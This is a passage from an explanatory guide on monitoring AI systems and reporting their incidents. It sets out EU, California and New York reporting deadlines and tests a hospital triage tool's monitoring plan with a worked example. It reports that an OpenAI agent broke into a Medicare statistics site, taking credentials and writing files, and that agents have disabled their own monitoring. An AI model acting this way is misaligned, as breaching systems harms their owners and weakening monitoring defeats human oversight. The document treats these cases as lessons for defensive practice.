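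California and New York regulate a much smaller group, the developers of "frontier" models. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The final version of the Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*).

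| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider becomes aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider becomes aware of a death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider becomes aware of another serious incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
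| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

New York's "reasonable belief" condition makes it harder for a developer to delay the deadline by extending its investigation. The first report can be a short, plain statement, and the developer can amend it later. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

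The EU definition leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. California and New York count a near miss only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Their other categories require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, does accept near misses. They add that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

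If the triage assistant labelled a heart attack routine and a nurse spotted the message in time, the hospital would not have to report it under any of these laws. It should log the case anyway, because the same error could harm another patient. If the patient died, a European hospital that counted as the provider would have 10 days to report once the duty applied, and medical-device rules might set a separate deadline. The plan should name the person who decides whether an incident is reportable and have that person start work when the alarm goes off.

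A hospital can't rely on state reports to learn about its vendor's faults, because New York and California (under SB 53, text on CounselStack) exempt those reports from public-records requests. This makes it more important that the contract requires the vendor to notify the hospital of faults.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The company told the government in September. The model was internal and OpenAI never intended to release it, but a similar delay could just as easily follow an incident with a released agent.

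The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the site. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

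Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian, reports the 22 September request for details.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site |
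| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have now heard about the breach |
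| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The breach is public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Senior officials learned of it nine days later. In July, agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found the earlier breach only because that incident prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

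According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and the response, and describes the breach as a new kind of cyber incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

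Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which suited malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident of this kind.

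A notification trigger would have shortened the delay most reliably. Once the developer documented a probable break-in at another organisation, a named person there would have 72 hours to phone that organisation's security team, send the preliminary findings and get an acknowledgement. If none came within a day, the same person would contact the national cyber security agency. Services Australia would then have known by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, even if OpenAI had been no better at detecting break-ins.

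A preliminary report from OpenAI, with a promise of corrections, would have given the agency time to fix the vulnerability. The best argument for OpenAI's decision to wait is that early findings can be wrong, but waiting didn't prevent errors here. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and in its statement later that month it acknowledged that the model had retrieved some.

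A detection trigger that suspends any agent running commands on an outside server and alerts an engineer could have saved more time. But it is harder to build, because this agent sent its commands through the site's public reporting interface, where they might have looked like ordinary requests for data. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. The government could have cut most of the last nine days by requiring that any developer's report of a break-in by an AI agent go to national cyber security officials the same day.

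The American deadlines probably would not have helped. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Medicare breach, and New York's law was not yet in force. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of that breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

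PM&C recommended that the Australian government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backs the review's 18 recommendations and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If the deadline runs from discovery, as California's does, it could shorten a delay like the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but not one like the 54 days before that, when nobody had noticed the breach.

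## Testing the plan before relying on it

The triage assistant's plan now has metrics, thresholds, owners and triggers, but nobody has yet seen it work. If the first month passes without an alarm, the tool may be fine, or the alarms may be going to someone who has left the hospital. The hospital can check whether the plan works by testing it on known problems.

### Replaying past problems

In a replay, an analyst takes stored data from a period with a known problem and runs the plan's calculations one day at a time. Each day's calculation may use only the data staff would have had that day. If the ground truth took 30 days to arrive, the replay must delay it by 30 days too, or the plan will appear to detect problems sooner than it would in practice. The hospital could replay last winter's flu wave by running the tool on the stored messages and noting when each alarm would have gone off.

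When Kore and colleagues ran their monitor on stored X-rays, it detected the arrival of COVID-19 only after a delay. In separate tests, they artificially raised the share of male patients. The monitor never detected the change in samples of 500 images, but in samples of 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40%. Some small clinics need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so a test on stored data from a whole hospital group can make monitoring look much faster than it would be at one site.

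A threshold also looks better in a replay than it would in use if someone chose it by looking at the same data. In the *KAISEN* simulations, missed shifts and false alarms depended much more on which patients a run included than on the disease. The same threshold was too sensitive for some groups of patients and not sensitive enough for others. The hospital should therefore set its thresholds using one winter's messages and test them on another's.

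### Inserting faults into a test copy

Past data contain only problems that have already happened. To test the plan against other problems, engineers can run a duplicate of the triage assistant on copies of real messages and withhold its labels from staff. They then break the duplicate on purpose, without telling the metrics' owners when or how.

Records of real incidents can help the hospital choose which faults to test. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with incidents in other cloud services. Two researchers then independently classified the symptoms, causes and fixes in a smaller set of severe generative AI incidents. The right-hand column below adds a matching test for the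 hospital.

| Cause | Share of severe incidents | Fault the hospital could insert |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network failures | 27.2% | Drop a tenth of the requests |
| Wrong, missing or conflicting settings | 24.5% | Run too few copies of the tool for the morning rush |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% | File error messages as "routine" |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% | Send messages with an empty medication field |
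| Mistakes by operators | 12.7% | Let a password expire |

Most of these faults are unrelated to the quality of the model. Invalid outputs were the main symptom in only 14.5% of the severe incidents, and some infrastructure faults caused them too. For example, a damaged processor made a model write gibberish. Engineers resolved only 15.2% of the incidents by rollback, so the hospital also needs to practise other repairs.

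The test faults should include some that leave the inputs looking normal. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a simulated change cut a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that tracked only inputs gave a reliable warning.

Inserted faults can also be too easy to detect. If engineers switch a random 5% of urgent labels to routine, the misses will be spread evenly across topics, but real faults often affect one kind of message, such as those about rashes. *KAISEN* includes a tool for diagnosing why error rates differ between groups of patients. The tool classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when the researchers pointed it at the wrong data columns, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

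Suppose the hospital's engineers simulate an unannounced vendor update that lowers the catch rate to 85%. The sentinel set shows the drop overnight, but the engineer on call does nothing because the rollback trigger begins with "after a change" and nobody has announced one. The hospital deletes those words, because a large fall in the sentinel score is reason enough to roll back.

The engineers then switch off the logging. The refusal count drops to zero, which looks like an improvement on the dashboard, so the hospital adds an alarm for missing data. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that AI agents have also weakened their own monitoring. Monitoring therefore needs its own health check, which the monitored system must not be able to alter.

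### Rehearsing an alarm at night

A rehearsal tests whether staff can be reached and know what to do. In one invented rehearsal, at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, an engineer makes the test copy stop flagging messages, which should trigger a level 4 response. The medical manager on call has 30 minutes to switch the tool off, but the call goes to voicemail, and the deputy's number is on an intranet page that the switchboard can't open. After 30 minutes, the software starts sending every message to staff unsorted, as the plan requires. The two nurses on duty see a longer queue but don't know that they should read all of it.

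Hospitals already hold exercises like this for other emergencies. NHS England's *NHS core standards for emergency preparedness, resilience and response guidance* requires at least a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise (where staff talk through a scenario without carrying it out) every year and a live exercise every three years. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide to failures of electronic health records, recommends training and testing staff on outage procedures. It also recommends a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the failed system, which would have solved the intranet problem.

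These intervals suit the triage assistant's phone calls and discussions, but three years is too long to wait for a live test of the fallback. The vendor may have replaced the model several times by then, and many of the nurses will have changed jobs. The hospital could run the live test once a year, on a quiet day, with extra readers standing by.

### Reconstructing a case from the logs

To test the logs, someone outside the engineering team picks ten messages from three months ago and tries to work out what happened to each. The logs should show the message, the label, the model version, the prompt, the documents the tool retrieved, and when a staff member first opened the message. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend a dated, tamper-evident record of every change to the system, including changes to its safety filters and tool access.

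Three months is a useful test because logs often expire sooner. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring system on past chest X-rays at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK. The system kept its raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could not redo the analysis and reported two of the three kinds of monitoring only for the other trust.

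The study supports its conclusion that such monitoring is feasible in a hospital. It provides much less evidence about how many faults the system would detect, because the researchers didn't insert any and neither vendor updated its model during the study.

### Measuring how well the plan works

For each test and each real problem, the hospital should record whether an alarm detected the problem, how long detection took, how long after the alarm the first protective action was taken, and whether a person reported the problem before the monitoring detected it. It should also count false alarms.

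These counts need fixed rules. Iovine and colleagues count an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set window after a fault begins, and as false if it comes outside any such window. They leave out repeated alarms and combine the results into one score between 0 and 1:

Score = (share of faults found) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / window)

Suppose engineers insert 20 faults and allow 28 days to detect them. Alarms find 16 of the faults after an average of 7 days, and there are 4 false alarms. The score multiplies the share of faults found (16/20 = 0.8), the share of alarms that were correct (16/20 = 0.8) and the average share of the window left at detection (21/28 = 0.75), which gives 0.48.

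The score can help compare two versions of a plan on the same test, but it is a poor predictor of how a plan will perform in daily use. The engineers inserted so many faults that only 20% of the alarms in this test were false. Suppose the 4 false alarms came from two years of data, and real use brings one serious fault in that time. At the test's 80% detection rate, staff can expect 4 false alarms for every 0.8 real ones, which makes 83% of alarms false. The hospital should therefore also report false alarms per year. The test also had only 20 faults, so finding 16 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

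Sidhu and colleagues recommend setting a target for the average time to detection, in proportion to the system's risks, but suggest no figures. The hospital can derive its targets from its limit of 50 extra missed messages per fault, after allowing time to respond.

| Fault | Target for detection | What the plan achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Tool labels every message routine | 12 hours | 2.4 hours, from the check for 200 messages without a flag |
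| Model update cuts the catch rate to 90% | 8 days | The next morning, from the sentinel set |
| Change in patients' messages cuts the catch rate to 90% | 8 days | About 5 weeks on average, from the weekly sample |

The plan misses the last target before anyone has used it. Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance what they will do if they exceed a target, and give an external audit as an example. Here the hospital's board has to choose between paying for more reading and accepting a longer delay.

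An average detection time also leaves out the faults that nobody found. If a plan detects three faults after one day each and misses a fourth, its average is still one day. The hospital should report the number of undetected faults beside the average, and add each one to the average once somebody discovers it.

An organisation could recalibrate its thresholds monthly or quarterly, as well as after major changes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging and validating each recalibration decision. The hospital could validate a new threshold by running the same inserted faults again.

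### Problems that people report first

At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and automated monitors reported the rest, whereas people reported only 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how new the generative AI services were, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and it was often users who noticed invalid outputs.

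Monitors might still have caught some of the 38.3% of incidents, because a customer may have complained before an alarm went off. But the share of problems that monitors missed could be higher, since the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

In the same study, 11.0% of the generative AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people. These people were engineers and business customers, so patients' complaints may be less reliable. Even so, a hospital that investigates every alarm should probably not leave complaints for a monthly meeting.

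Human reports were harder to handle in other ways. Engineers took longer to resolve them and had to pass 14.3% to a different team, compared with about 9% of automated reports. Automated reports often included the name of the failing service and a link to a troubleshooting guide. The hospital's complaint form can provide some of the same help by asking for a screenshot and the time the patient sent the message, so that the patient safety officer can find the matching log entry.

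A hospital should track the share of problems that people report before monitoring detects them, but it should not set a target for reducing that share, because the easiest way to meet the target would be to make complaining harder.

### Six months with the triage assistant

The following six months are invented, like the rest of the example. "Extra misses" are urgent messages left in the routine queue beyond the number expected without the fault.

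In month two, at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the vendor moves its customers to a new model version without notice. The catch rate falls from 95% to 85%. When the sentinel set runs at 2 a.m., the model catches 168 of the 200 urgent messages, well below the threshold of 184, and a second run gives 171. By 4 a.m., the engineer on call has switched back to the earlier version, which the contract keeps available. The new version was live for 18 hours and caused about 8 extra misses. Engineers run that day's unflagged messages through the restored version, and in the morning clinicians find the patients whose urgent messages were missed. With only the weekly sample, detection would have taken about two weeks on average, and the new version would have caused about 135 extra misses.

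In month three, a winter flu wave doubles the number of urgent messages, and the tool's misses rise from 5 a day to 10. The weekly sample contains 4 misses, too few to trigger an alarm. But the data analyst's weekly report shows a jump in messages about fever and breathing, so the analyst orders an extra sample of 1,000 unflagged messages. Two days later, clinicians have found 6 misses in it, which suggests about 10 a day.

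The sentinel score has not changed, so the senior physician doesn't roll anything back and instead has staff read all the unflagged messages about fever and breathing. These 200 daily messages contain 6 of the 10 daily misses, and reading them takes more than three extra hours a day. By the time the reading starts, nine days have passed, with 45 extra misses.

In month four, one weekly sample contains six misses. Clinicians spend about 17 hours reading 1,000 more unflagged messages and find only two more misses, so the physician closes the case as a false alarm. In the same month, the hospital adds a model judge that screens every unflagged message. It picks out about 40 a day, and clinicians read those the same evening. On average, 4 of the 40 are urgent messages that the triage assistant missed.

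In month five, the judge's vendor updates it on a Wednesday, and it begins to find only 2 of the triage assistant's 5 daily misses. The judge still flags almost as many messages, 38 a day instead of 40, and the weekly sample doesn't change because the triage assistant is working as before. Every Monday, however, the judge regrades a fixed set that includes the 50 urgent messages the assistant missed before launch. It normally flags 40 of them, and the alarm threshold is 34. This time it flags 20. The engineer restores the old judge that day and moves the check from weekly to nightly. By then, the updated judge has overlooked about 10 more misses than the old one would have.

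### The fault that escaped

At the start of month four, an update to the patients' app starts cutting off messages after 1,000 characters. This affects 4% of messages, or 80 a day. Some patients describe a long history and mention chest pain only at the end. The tool never receives that part, so it labels about two additional urgent messages a day as routine.

Nothing in the plan detects this. Engineers send the sentinel messages straight to the tool, so they never pass through the app. The clinicians who read the weekly sample see the shortened text from the log and agree that the messages are routine. The judge reads the same text. Emergency visits after unflagged messages rise from about 40 in 28 days to 46, which is within normal variation.

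A patient complains on day 19, and the complaints office files it as a delay. The patient safety officer sees it in the 28-day review, but a single complaint is not unusual. On day 63, a daughter sends a screenshot of her father's message. The officer compares it with the log and finds that the second half is missing.

| Problem | What revealed it | Time to detection | Who acted | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
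| Vendor update | Sentinel set | 16 hours | Engineer on call | 8 |
| Flu wave | Weekly mix of topics | 7 days | Data analyst, then senior physician | 45 |
| Judge update | Regraded fixed set | 5 days | Engineer on call | 10 |
| Shortened messages | A complaint | 63 days | Patient safety officer | 126 |

The shortened messages caused two-thirds of the extra misses, although they added only two a day. Without this fault, the average detection time would be about 4 days instead of 19.

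The hospital makes four changes to the plan. Engineers send 20 long sentinel messages through the patients' app every night. Clinicians reviewing the weekly sample open each message as the patient sent it. The data analyst adds message length to the weekly report. Any complaint about a delay goes the same day to the patient safety officer, who has two days to compare the patient's copy with the log. This last rule alone would have exposed the fault by day 21, limiting the extra misses to 42 instead of 126. Engineers then shorten messages in the test copy, and the new sentinel check detects the change on the first night.

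The tool's ordinary errors still matter more than any of these faults. It would miss 5 urgent messages a day, or about 910 in six months, while performing exactly as it did at release. The judge that the hospital added in month four recovered about 350 of them. A plan that only measured changes from the baseline would not have led to that improvement.

### A checklist for judging someone else's plan

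*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends examining both an organisation's processes and their results. For a monitoring plan, that means asking for records as well as the document. A reviewer with an afternoon could ask:

1. What is the worst thing this system could do without anyone complaining, and which metric would reveal it?
2. Can an outsider recalculate one of the metrics from its written definition and the logs?
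3. Where did the baseline come from, how many cases does it include, and does it cover the groups most likely to be harmed?
4. How long would it take to detect a moderate decline, and how many people would it affect by then?
5. Who gets the alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, what can that person do without asking, and when did somebody last test this?
6. What happens if nobody answers?
7. Can staff do the work without the system, and for how long?
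8. Do the reviewers and automated checks see what the user actually sent?
9. What happened after the last three alarms and the last three complaints?
10. Which fault did the plan miss, and what did the organisation change afterwards?
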